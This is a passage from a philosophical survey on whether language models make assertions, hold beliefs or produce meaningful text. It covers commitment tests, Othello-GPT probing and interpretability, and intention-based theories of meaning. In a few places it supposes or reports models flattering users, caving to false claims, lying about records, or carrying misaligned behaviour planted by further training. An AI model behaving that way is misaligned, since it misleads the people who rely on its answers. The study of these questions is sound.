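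Leighton's case combines a claim about consistency with a claim about self-consciousness, and only the first is easy to test. Engineers could build a travel assistant that kept a record of its advice, detected when a new timetable made some of it wrong, and wrote to everyone affected. By Leighton's own method, we should then ask what self-consciousness would add to the explanation. It might explain why blame would be appropriate, but we wouldn't need it to explain why travellers could rely on the assistant's reasons. Leighton says that better training will not close the gap, but he also says that his analysis covers only current types of system, so he should allow that much of what he calls ownership could come by degrees.

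*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication to reach a similar verdict. It argues that chatbots are not full communicative agents because, although they adapt to what users write, they do not reflect on norms and redirect their conduct accordingly. The paper includes reflection in its definition of such an agent, whereas Leighton's method requires a reason for including it.

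### What a speaker has to lose

The most serious objection concerns what happens to a speaker whose reasons turn out to be bad. When a railway clerk tells a passenger that the train leaves at 9:10, she risks her standing. If she is wrong, the passenger can complain, colleagues will trust her less, and after enough mistakes nobody will accept her word. On this view, this risk is part of what makes her words an assertion and not just an informative noise. Brandom himself ties the authority of a claim to the responsibility to justify it.

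The assistant is not exposed in this way. It loses nothing if the user misses her train and loses her morning. If she asks for an explanation the next day, it may have no record of the conversation, yet it will readily explain advice it does not remember giving. Later travellers will trust it as much as she did. The table above would then record only how the user keeps track of the claims in a text, as a reader might do with an anonymous leaflet.

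*AI Assertion* turns this into a formal requirement. To assert, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models fine-tuned for accuracy may meet the first condition, but they fail the second. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, calls their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but no speaker who undertakes the commitments. Fenoglio holds that no behaviour could establish standing as such a speaker, and that even a model's accurate reports about its own internal states would not be commitments unless the model had to answer for them.

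There is also a practical reason to care about exposure. Suppose a ticket seller would gain g by misleading a passenger, and would lose L if caught, which happens with probability p. She has a selfish reason to be honest only if

pL > g.

L is zero for the assistant, so this inequality gives a listener no reason to trust it. But the inequality matters only for speakers who have something to gain. A departure board also has nothing to lose, and passengers sensibly rely on it because it has no motive to mislead them. A language model falls somewhere between the seller and the board. It earns no money, but if its training rewarded pleasing answers, it may tend to tell the user that she can still catch the train.

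### Dividing responsibility

One reply is that different people and systems can hold different parts of responsibility. Suppose the railway clerk was a temporary worker who has since left and forgotten the passenger. The passenger can still complain to the railway, which has a record of the sale, can refund the fare, and now answers for the reason the clerk gave. Similarly, an assistant might answer challenges during the conversation while the company that runs it keeps the records and pays for mistakes. Leighton also divides responsibility, holding developers responsible for how they train a model, deployers for where they use it, and users for what they check before relying on it.

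A critic can point out that the clerk still has standing to lose with her next employer and her friends. Even on her last day, when the railway can no longer punish her, she generally has to answer for what she says, whereas the assistant does not. The comparison therefore shows that a speaker need not suffer personally for each mistake, but not that a speaker could do without any standing.

Another difficulty is identifying which organisation is responsible for what an assistant says. If an assistant speaks on a company's behalf, its output might count as the company's assertion, which philosophers call proxy assertion. Sambrotta rejects this for typical chatbots, because no identifiable person or body takes responsibility for the content. That is plausible when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about medieval farming, but less so when a railway's own assistant tells a customer when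 its trains leave. If the railway's terms disclaim all responsibility for the answer, though, the customer should treat it as a tip and check the timetable.

*Chatting with Bots* considers how assertion develops and argues for a middle category, "proto-assertion", which falls short of full assertion. A toddler who says the train is coming can be right or wrong, and adults correct her, long before anyone would hold her responsible if someone relied on her and missed it. Sambrotta replies that a toddler has begun to grasp what follows from what, whereas a model responds only to statistical norms about which words occur together.

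His contrast between inference and statistics is doubtful, because training on statistics may have given a model the ability to track what follows from what. In the train case, a model that merely continued a familiar pattern of apology might repeat the 8:30 advice, while one that tracked the inference would change the time to 8:15 and keep the length of the walk the same. Success on many unfamiliar cases would be good evidence that a model tracks inferences. The toddler comparison is weaker on another point, since adults correct a toddler partly to make her responsible later, and people can correct a chatbot without that aim.

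### Testing whether a system is committed to a norm

Dividing responsibility gives the user someone to complain to, but she would also like to know whether the assistant will keep telling the truth when that becomes difficult. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a test for this. He starts from the idea that someone committed to a norm may break it, but must be ready to accept criticism and try to do better, so obeying the norm is not enough for commitment.

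Fleig-Goldstein's test uses resource-rationality. A strategy is resource-rational if it achieves a given goal, in a given environment, as well as any strategy could under the system's constraints, such as limited memory. A system has a meta-reflective capacity towards a goal if it remains resource-rational when those constraints change. If they tighten, it finds the best remaining way to pursue the goal, and if they loosen, it makes use of the added resources. He claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for being committed to the goal.

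Suppose a tester wants to know whether the travel assistant is committed to giving only reliable departure times. She scores each correct time as 1, each wrong time as −9, and each admission that it does not know as 0. If a time has probability r of being right, giving it has an expected score of

r − 9(1 − r) = 10r − 9,

which is positive only if r is above 0.9. With a live timetable that is right 99 per cent of the time, the assistant should answer. If the tester cuts the connection and leaves it with an old timetable that is right 80 per cent of the time, it should admit that it does not know. Over 100 questions, a system that always answers can expect 90 points with the live timetable and −100 without it. A system that never answers scores 0 both times. Only a system that changes its strategy does as well as possible in both conditions, with 90 and 0.

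A thorough test of a current assistant would vary much more than the timetable. The tester could insist on a wrong time without evidence, put the right one in the middle of a very long document, or limit how much the model may write before answering. She should also make the task easier, for instance by restoring the live timetable halfway through a conversation, and see whether the assistant corrects what it wrote earlier. Changing something that doesn't affect the task's difficulty, such as the colour of the page, would prove nothing. To judge the results, she needs to know how well a system with the same constraints could have done, which is hard to establish except in simple cases like this one.

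Fleig-Goldstein thinks that language models already have some limited commitments. GPT-3 would often accept a user's false claim that 3 + 3 is 7, whereas GPT-4 stuck with 6. He counts this as a commitment to rational norms, though one that breaks down under very different conditions than people's commitments do. He also describes image generators that, when asked for a room with no elephant, drew one with an elephant, apologised, and drew another elephant. Newer models handle that request better, but the test should still catch cases where a model apologises and then repeats its mistake.

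The strength of a commitment depends on the conditions that break it. Suppose one assistant gives unreliable times only when it loses the live timetable, while another does so both when it loses the timetable and whenever a user insists. The first is more committed to giving reliable times. If instead one fails only without the timetable and the other only when a user insists, this comparison doesn't rank them. Fleig-Goldstein makes the same point about two vegans, one who eats meat only when a restaurant has nothing else and one who eats it only to avoid embarrassing a host.

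He accepts that very simple things can pass the test to a small degree. A toaster that ordered more bread when it ran out would be committed to making toast, and even a stream that finds a way round a boulder might have a very weak commitment to flowing downhill. So passing the test for just any goal does not make a system a giver of reasons. The goal has to concern reasons themselves, such as withdrawing claims that the system can no longer support.

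"Commitment" also means something different here than in Brandom's theory. A con man who promises to repay a loan is committed, in Brandom's sense, as soon as he speaks, because others may hold him to it. But he would fail Fleig-Goldstein's test for a commitment to repaying. The test therefore cannot show that the travel assistant committed itself in Brandom's sense by writing "9:10", only whether it would behave like someone who took such a commitment seriously. That behavior is much of what listeners hope to secure by making speakers face consequences.

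Failing the test does not always count against a system's competence, since people also excuse some lapses. Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes excusable failures, whose cause the agent could not reasonably have overcome, from forgivable ones, which deserve blame but which the agent can learn to avoid. Other failures undermine competence altogether because the agent cannot improve enough. The travel assistant's forgetfulness between conversations seems excusable, because it cannot give itself a memory. But if it gives every traveller the same outdated time after each of them has corrected it, it also cannot improve, which undermines its competence. Fleig-Goldstein expects people to settle such cases partly by considering the system's job, since nobody would keep a pocket calculator that got one sum in a hundred wrong. Repeating a corrected mistake to every new traveller would disqualify an assistant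 whose job is to give train times.

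## The view that belief requires inner representations

Representationalists about belief think the accounts described so far miss what a belief is, because none of them requires looking inside the machine. On the representationalist view, the pharmacy assistant believes there is no approval only if some state inside it represents that there is no approval and helps cause its behavior. Its messages and refusals are evidence of that state.

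### Fodor and the belief box

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of this view. Ludwig, in *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, sums it up in three claims. First, thinking takes place in an inner system of symbols that combine as words do in a language. Second, to believe or want something is to stand in a computational relation to a sentence of that system. Third, beliefs are separate items, stored in a "belief box", that cause further thoughts and actions.

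In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a version of this account but dislike the image of a belief box, because it suggests a single store. They think the box is really meant to separate the content of a state from the attitude someone takes to it. For example, a pharmacist can believe, doubt or hope that the doctor has approved a dose. Fodor can say that the same inner sentence plays a different role in each case.

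Beliefs may also be held in several unconnected stores. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that it was parallel to a certain railway, and that the railway ran east–west. If he stored these beliefs separately, he could hold all three without noticing the conflict.

### What stored beliefs explain

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum draw much of their case from experiments in psychology. In one, people told to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts. Both instructions select the same 26 cards. If a belief about which cards to pick were only a disposition to pick them, both groups would have the same belief, and it could not explain the difference in speed. Representationalists can explain the difference by saying that the second group's belief contains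 two negations, so when people in that group recognise a spade, they still have to work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart.

In another experiment, from 1959, people did a pointless task of turning knobs and then agreed to tell others that it had been fun. Those paid $1 for this lie later said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 justified the lie but $1 did not, so lying for $1 conflicted with people's belief that they were good, and they removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think such explanations require beliefs that causally interact.

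Some representationalists pose a dilemma for dispositionalists. A glass does not break from fragility alone, since something has to hit it. A dispositionalist who wants beliefs to cause actions must therefore say which underlying state does the causing. It is unlikely to be one kind of brain state, because nobody has found a kind that everyone with a given belief shares. If it is a mental representation, the dispositionalist has conceded that belief requires inner representations.

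A dispositionalist can reply that the cause of a disposition need not be part of the disposition, as with extraversion. On this view, the card experiment shows only how human beings hold an instruction in mind. If the alien tax lawyer Rudolfo sorted the cards equally fast under both instructions, nobody would conclude that he had no belief about his task.

The knob experiment raises a harder question for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who use the laws of cognitive science to determine which relation to a representation counts as believing. Psychologists found those laws by studying people. An assistant that never changed its mind to protect its self-image would break one of them, but that seems a poor reason to deny that it has beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could keep only the laws that hold for every believer, but that would require first deciding which machines are believers.

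Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that representationalists commit themselves to too much about how minds work. One difficulty is saying which representations do the causing. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than 127, and she can hardly have stored a sentence for each. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that she believes only what she has stored and infers the rest when asked. Inference takes time, so other things being equal she should be slower to agree that there are fewer than 127 planets than that there are eight. This makes the question testable, but it also implies that people do not believe many things we would ordinarily say they believe.

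### Block's lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives an argument for examining a system's internal workings that doesn't rely on human psychology. Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation about anything. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A team of programmers writes down every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth.

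Ned Block imagines a machine whose programmers have stored a sensible reply to anything a judge might type. He thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. The system need not work as we do, and he would count Martians with very different mental processes as intelligent. Block was writing about intelligence, but the machine is also a problem for anyone who thinks that the right behaviour is enough for belief.

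One reply concerns the size of the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are

10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

strings of twenty words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of them are nonsense, but the machine needs a reply to each. Nobody could build it, so any real machine that converses this well must work out its replies from something far smaller than a list. Block can answer that a definition of belief has to be right about imaginary machines too. That is fair, although our intuitions about a machine larger than the universe may not be reliable.

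An interpretationist might instead accept that the machine has beliefs. Suppose someone types a customer's record into it and it replies as the pharmacy assistant would. Block could say that the pun belongs to a programmer, but no programmer believed that *this* customer has no approval, because none had heard of her. If anything has that belief, it is the machine, and a pharmacist could use the belief to predict its next reply. Many people will still find this hard to accept.

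Even if Block is right, representationalism does not follow, because his example rules out only one way of producing behaviour. Someone could add to a deflationary account the condition that a believer must not be reading its replies from a list, without requiring an inner sentence for each belief. The account would no longer be purely behavioural, but it would require much less of a machine than Fodor's does.

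Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally machines of Block's kind. They memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Sceptics can still suspect that models only fill gaps between memorised examples. Researchers have to examine what happens inside the models to settle that question.

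### Reading a board from a network

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on inner representations. A state must carry information about what it represents, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, match the structure of what it represents, and owe its role to a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, and their main example for the first two is a network that plays the board game Othello.

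In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the player then turns over the trapped discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as F5 D6 C3, without giving it the rules or a board. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the network has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Its task was to predict legal moves, whether or not they were good.

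Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and Li and colleagues tested whether it kept track of the board. They used probes, as Barman and colleagues later did for sums. The probes learned to predict whether each square was black, white or blank using only the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. The probes misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, or about one square per board.

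This result is old and comes from a model that is tiny by current standards, but it has held up. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

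### Why a probe is not enough

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the board, but Othello-GPT might not use that information. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two ways this could happen. The activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from the moves. Or the activations might encode the board, but the network might choose its moves without using it.

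To exclude both possibilities, researchers change the activations and see what the network does. Suppose it is Black's turn, and one row has an empty square followed by a white disc and then a black one. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. The researchers edit the activations so that the white disc registers as black, but leave the list of moves unchanged. If the network uses this representation, it should stop predicting the move, unless another line makes it legal. The edit should make no difference if the probe has found something the network doesn't use.

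When Li and colleagues edited the representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. This is good evidence for the second condition, that the representation has effects.

Researchers have more recently tried to trace a whole computation. Goldstein and Levinstein report that in 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku turned particular prompts into answers. When the model wrote rhyming verse, features for the rhyming word became active before it wrote the line that ended with that word. It answered some factual questions by combining facts that it had stored separately. Representationalists should welcome this second finding because it separates what a model has stored from what it infers, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum tried to do with reaction times. However, Friedman and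 Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the method replaces parts of the model with simpler components that imitate them, so the accuracy of its results depends on how closely those components match the originals.

Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. These "activation oracles" have uncovered misaligned behaviour that developers had introduced by further training. Goldstein and Levinstein think such methods reduce the worry about probes, because nobody has to choose a target property in advance. But the worry gets worse in one respect, because a small probe might work out the Othello board for itself, and an oracle, being a language model, can work out far more. Researchers still need to intervene on the first model to learn whether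 it uses the information in the oracle's answers.

### Reasoning, structure and selection

Fodor also required representations to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. A small network trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, offers some evidence that AI systems can meet this requirement. At first it memorised its training sums and did badly on new ones, but with more training it switched to a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. Othello-GPT fits the requirement less clearly, because later researchers found that it seems to choose moves using thousands of narrow rules, some of which conflict. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this may make its behaviour "less psychological".

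Models trained only on text provide evidence of matching structure. In Llama-2, the activations for place names are arranged in a way that closely resembles a map. Given only examples that paired shades of red with their numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could also match shades of blue with their codes. A match alone proves little, because the same structure fits many different things. Millière and Buckner therefore also require that the system's success depend on the match.

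The last condition is that a representation must be capable of being wrong. If a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and sometimes to bees, something must make it a representation of flies that is occasionally wrong, and not an infallible representation of flies-or-bees. Many philosophers appeal to evolution, arguing that the state represents flies because it exists as a result of helping frogs catch them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the same role for a network, by keeping the weights that reduce its errors. But pretraining rewards the prediction of text, and a state could help with that while tracking only what people tend to write. Millière and Buckner report a proposal that post-training gives states the role of tracking facts when it rewards factually accurate answers.

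Once a theory specifies what a state is supposed to represent, researchers can test whether a particular mistake comes from misrepresentation. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe shows that the model represents the subject as plural, and changing that representation to singular corrects the verb, the false representation probably caused the mistake.

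The auditor could use this method to find out whether the pharmacy assistant lied about an approval that was in the record. If its inner state registered no approval, and correcting the state corrected the message, the assistant made an error. If the state registered the approval all along, she has grounds to suspect a lie.

### From representation to belief

A state can represent an approval without being a belief that there is one. The assistant would also need some such state to wonder whether the doctor had approved or to write a story in which he did. Herrmann and Levinstein have therefore proposed four standards for calling an inner state a belief, which Millière and Buckner and Friedman and Duede both summarise:

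- **Accuracy:** the state tracks the truth on matters where we would expect the system to be right.
- **Coherence:** it fits logically with the system's other belief-like states.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the system relies on it in producing its output.

Researchers have tried to meet these standards by looking for a direction in a model's activations that separates statements it treats as true from those it treats as false. They train a probe on labelled sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on the negations of the training sentences, the probes did worse than chance. They had learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training set, such as being a simple positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia.

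A later finding by Bürger and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They found two signals, one that follows truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let g and s be the strengths of the two signals. If the second signal changes sign in negated sentences, a probe that adds the signals together gives

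t(g + s) for a positive sentence, and t(g − s) for a negated one.

With g = 1 and s = 2, a positive sentence that is true scores 3, but a negated sentence that is true scores −1, so the probe classifies it as false. The probe would misclassify every negated sentence while classifying every positive one correctly. A probe that used only the first signal would avoid this problem, and Bürger and colleagues report that this signal carries over to new topics. That would help with accuracy and uniformity. It is less clear whether models use such a signal to determine what they write.

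David Chalmers has proposed a broader programme, propositional interpretability, which aims to describe a system's inner workings in terms of attitudes to propositions. An auditor who knows that a feature for "approval" is active knows what the assistant is processing, but she would also like to know whether it believes there is no approval and wants to follow the policy. Millière and Buckner describe the programme as a search for generalised attitudes that leave out features peculiar to human belief and desire, so researchers can pursue it without first deciding whether models have minds like ours. It looks inside the system for attitudes similar to the quasi-beliefs that Chalmers defined by behaviour.

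### Why inner states need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that looking inside a system cannot, by itself, identify a belief. Their main example is the difference between believing a proposition and accepting it. People accept a proposition when they treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe it. A pharmacist who doubts that her records are complete may still accept that they are while serving customers. Her acceptance guides what she does, applies to many customers and has to fit with her other assumptions, so it could satisfy much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief.

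Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. The pharmacist would stop relying on the records if a mistake could kill someone, even if she had learned nothing new about them. To find out whether the assistant believes or merely accepts that its record is complete, an auditor has to change the stakes and the evidence separately and watch what it does. Using a probe trained on sentences labelled true and false does not test these effects separately.

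A related difficulty is that researchers must choose what to look for. A probe trained to detect whether sentences are true might instead detect whether experts widely believe them, since the two labels would agree on most sentences. Even in Othello, researchers get very different results depending on whether they label occupied squares as black or white, or as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

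Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark through electric fields. Biologists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that prey produce signals covering a much smaller area. When they applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers to study models in the same order, varying the prompts, tools and earlier conversation before looking for mechanisms. They doubt that interpretability will supply even the largest part of the answer, though they don't reject it.

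We first identify beliefs through behaviour, and a representationalist can accept this, since we often identify a hidden cause through its effects. But she also relies on behaviour to say what makes a state a belief. On Fodor's account, a state is a belief partly because of what it does, and people learned what beliefs do from the conduct of believers. Even the Othello intervention had a behavioural result, a change in the predicted moves. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question of machine belief to be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because engineers have complete access to a model's internals. But that access helps only once somebody knows what role beliefs play.

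Interpretationists and dispositionalists depend much less on inner evidence, because they don't identify a belief with anything inside the network. Such evidence is still useful to them in practice, since a disposition covers untested situations and an auditor can ask only so many questions. If engineers found that a single state produced the assistant's replies, stock orders and messages to the dispensary, the auditor would have reason to expect these to agree in the next case too, much as someone can examine a glass under a microscope to predict whether it will break.

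So both camps should want many of the same experiments on actual language models, in which researchers alter an inner state and see whether the system's behavior changes across many tasks as we would expect if a belief had changed. They would still disagree about Block's machine and about Schwitzgebel's alien, whose inner workings are unlike ours. They could also disagree about a real system. Suppose the assistant acted in every way as though there were no approval, but engineers found only thousands of narrow rules and no state representing the missing approval. Dennett could say the assistant believed there was no approval, and Fodor would have to say it did not.

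## The view that meaning and belief require intentions or consciousness

Fodor would be satisfied if engineers found a state in the pharmacy assistant that represented the missing approval and guided its conduct, but other philosophers would not. Some hold that the assistant's message to the customer has meaning only if it came from something with the right intentions. Others hold that only something with feelings can believe that the approval is missing. If the claim about meaning is right, the auditor's evidence is also in doubt, because much of it consists of sentences she took to be meaningful.

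### The argument from intentions

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed to explain what a speaker means in terms of her intentions. Leighton illustrates the proposal with someone who shouts "Fire!" in a crowded theatre. She intends the audience to believe that there is a fire, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. If she had shouted because of a nervous tic, people might still have run for the exits, but on Grice's account she would have meant nothing by it.

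Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, rely on a simpler kind of intention than Grice's. Their argument runs:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have those intentions.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she is talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

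They then extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could have meant something else under other conventions. In Canada "boot" means footwear, while in Britain it can also mean the storage space at the back of a car. A speaker has to connect her words to one set of conventions, and her intentions help her do so.

A child can talk without having the concept of a convention, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak, the link between that thought and her speech is her implicit intention to talk about the animal, even if she can't describe it.

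### Do language models lack these intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for the second premise from how models process text. Software splits the text into tokens, chosen for their frequency rather than their meaning, and the model represents each token by a list of numbers called a vector. The vector for "bat" is the same whether the text concerns animals or cricket. Transformers can also process protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in their design specifies that the vectors stand for words. Since training only rewards predicting the right token, Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.

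The point about vectors applies only to the start of the computation. Attention then changes the vector for "bat" according to the surrounding words, and Leighton lists word meanings in context among the things attention captures. The point about training is also weaker than it looks, because Othello-GPT was trained only to predict tokens but developed states that tracked the board and affected its predictions.

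Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations, and the board is only one of them. But a set of neurons does too, so they still need to say what gives Sita's concepts their meaning and why nothing similar could give a model's vectors meaning.

### Does meaning need a speaker's intentions?

Leighton mainly objects to a related argument, that models lack linguistic competence because they lack communicative intentions. He thinks its first premise builds Grice's theory into the definition of competence, so models fail by definition. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without intentions about what her parent will recognise. When a judge says "I hereby sentence you", the words get their force more from her office than from her psychology.

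These examples count against requiring nested intentions, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the toddler has them implicitly. Leighton's separate reply is that maps, diagrams and mathematical expressions have no intentions either. He thinks they have content because people draw conclusions from them, correct them and act on them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a mapmaker had intentions, so the comparison is not decisive.

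A better reason to doubt the first premise is that the bat example involves a speaker who has an intention. The example shows that her intention takes priority over what her listeners assume, but not that a word has no meaning when there is no intention behind it, because the conversation might then settle what it means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to allowing this. They say that when a model calls someone "tall", the content of its output is indeterminate, assuming that the model is not borrowing a standard of comparison from the user's prompt, but most of what a chatbot writes is a reply to a prompt.

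### Meaning from relations to the world

Externalists hold that what words and thoughts are about depends partly on things outside the speaker. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply this idea to AI. They imagine a bank that refuses a woman a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. When she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness, the bank shows her a diagram with about 150,000 weighted connections, which does not answer her question.

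Cappelen and Dever think the bank should look at the network's history and surroundings instead. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored for credit. With different training data, the same program might have estimated people's political affiliations.

Cappelen and Dever also think that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings. On one such theory, a man's visual experience represents a snake because his ancestors evolved to recognise snakes, but a program has no ancestors of that kind. They therefore look for more general relations. One of their principles, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, is that a system can refer to an object if that object is the main cause of some body of information in the system's training data.

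Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen appeal to deference instead. In their example, a student reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. She knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the mistake, she still refers to Peano, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can get names from the same community.

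Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deferring itself requires an intention. Kripke, whose work on names inspired much of externalism, held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as her source did. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give her pet aardvark that name, she is not deferring. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a very general intention to belong to the community would be enough, and they see no clear argument that models cannot have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that this intention could not determine which of the two meanings of "bat" is meant.

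Critics of Cappelen and Dever point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a name refers to the dominant source of a model's information about it, and that source is a famous boxer, then the model refers to the boxer even when it gives another Muhammad his credit score. This is a problem for the principle as stated, which mentions only training. An externalist could extend it to information that reaches a model later, through its prompt or a search. The pharmacy assistant's statements about a customer would then be about her because they come from her record.

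Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. A model trained on it could end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive to the statistics of text and not to its meaning. The example shows that weights alone do not fix meaning, but externalists already accept this. Cappelen and Dever describe a similar case, in which two people have identically organised brains but one has beliefs about water and the other about a different clear liquid that surrounds her.

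### Meaning from conceptual role

Some philosophers think a word gets its meaning from the role the associated concept plays in reasoning. On this view, someone means *and* by "and" if she is disposed to infer "A and B" from A and B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". A model with these dispositions would also mean *and* by "and", without needing contact with any object.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that many systems have the same structure. An electronic AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and an engineer can take 1 to stand for "on", "bright" or "high voltage". The structure also does not determine which logical word the gate computes. It computes "and" if 1 stands for true, but "or" if 1 stands for false, because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. So A and B must already express something true or false before "and" can have its usual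 meaning.

This is a good objection to the claim that structure alone is enough for meaning. It works less well against Leighton's account, in which observations and instrument readings can also count against a claim. These connect the structure to the world, as the customer's record does when it shows that the assistant was wrong.

### Why the outputs seem meaningful

Anyone who holds that a language model's outputs mean nothing has to explain how people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the outputs to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell "A bat is stuck in the window". Someone who finds the trail will naturally read it as English, in effect pretending that an English speaker wrote it. They call the meaning this reader gives the trail "ersatz meaning". People interpret a model's output in the way that is likely to teach them the most. For example, if a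 user asks whether any mammals can fly and the model answers that a bat can, the user assumes that "bat" refers to the animal, since the answer would otherwise be obviously false.

This account is close to Mallory's and faces the same objection. The person on the beach would admit that the trail doesn't really say anything, but users are less ready to admit this about a chatbot's answers. The ant's trail is also no guide to what is in the window, whereas a model's answers about bats are usually right, and the reader's pretence cannot explain this reliability.

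The auditor could accept that the pharmacy assistant's replies have only ersatz meaning and still use them as evidence. She can sort them by their ersatz meanings and test whether attributing to the assistant the belief that there is no approval predicts its next reply. But if she is an interpretationist, successful predictions would also give her reason to attribute intentions to the assistant, such as the intention to tell the customer what the record shows. The second premise would then be false, so the argument works against an interpretationist only if there is an independent reason to reject her theory of intentions.

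### A name that the model made up

A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, although the photocopier has no intentions, because the copy preserves the meaning of Carson's text. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's sentences can inherit meaning from its training data in a similar way. But such inheritance cannot explain how a model could refer to something by a name nobody has used for it before.

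Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for them, and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although they assume that nothing in the training data uses it for him. They also describe a harder task, in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them, and then uses the names to describe the picture.

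The name may get its reference from human intentions, such as the user's intention that it stand for whoever fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald reply with a case in which a program that generates prompts at random happens to produce their request. Nobody intended anything by the prompt, but the output would still seem to refer to Robespierre.

They find it more promising to appeal to readers, as in Cappelen and Dever's view that interpretations should maximise the interpreter's knowledge, but they object that this makes too many things meaningful. Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and the croak sounded like "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog would not be using an English word.

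If the model has intentions, it is easy to explain how its new name "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre, because on a standard theory people introduce a name by intending to use it for someone. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat such novel reference as some evidence that models have intentions. This is weak evidence against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, because they can say that the name refers to nobody and that readers supply Robespierre themselves.

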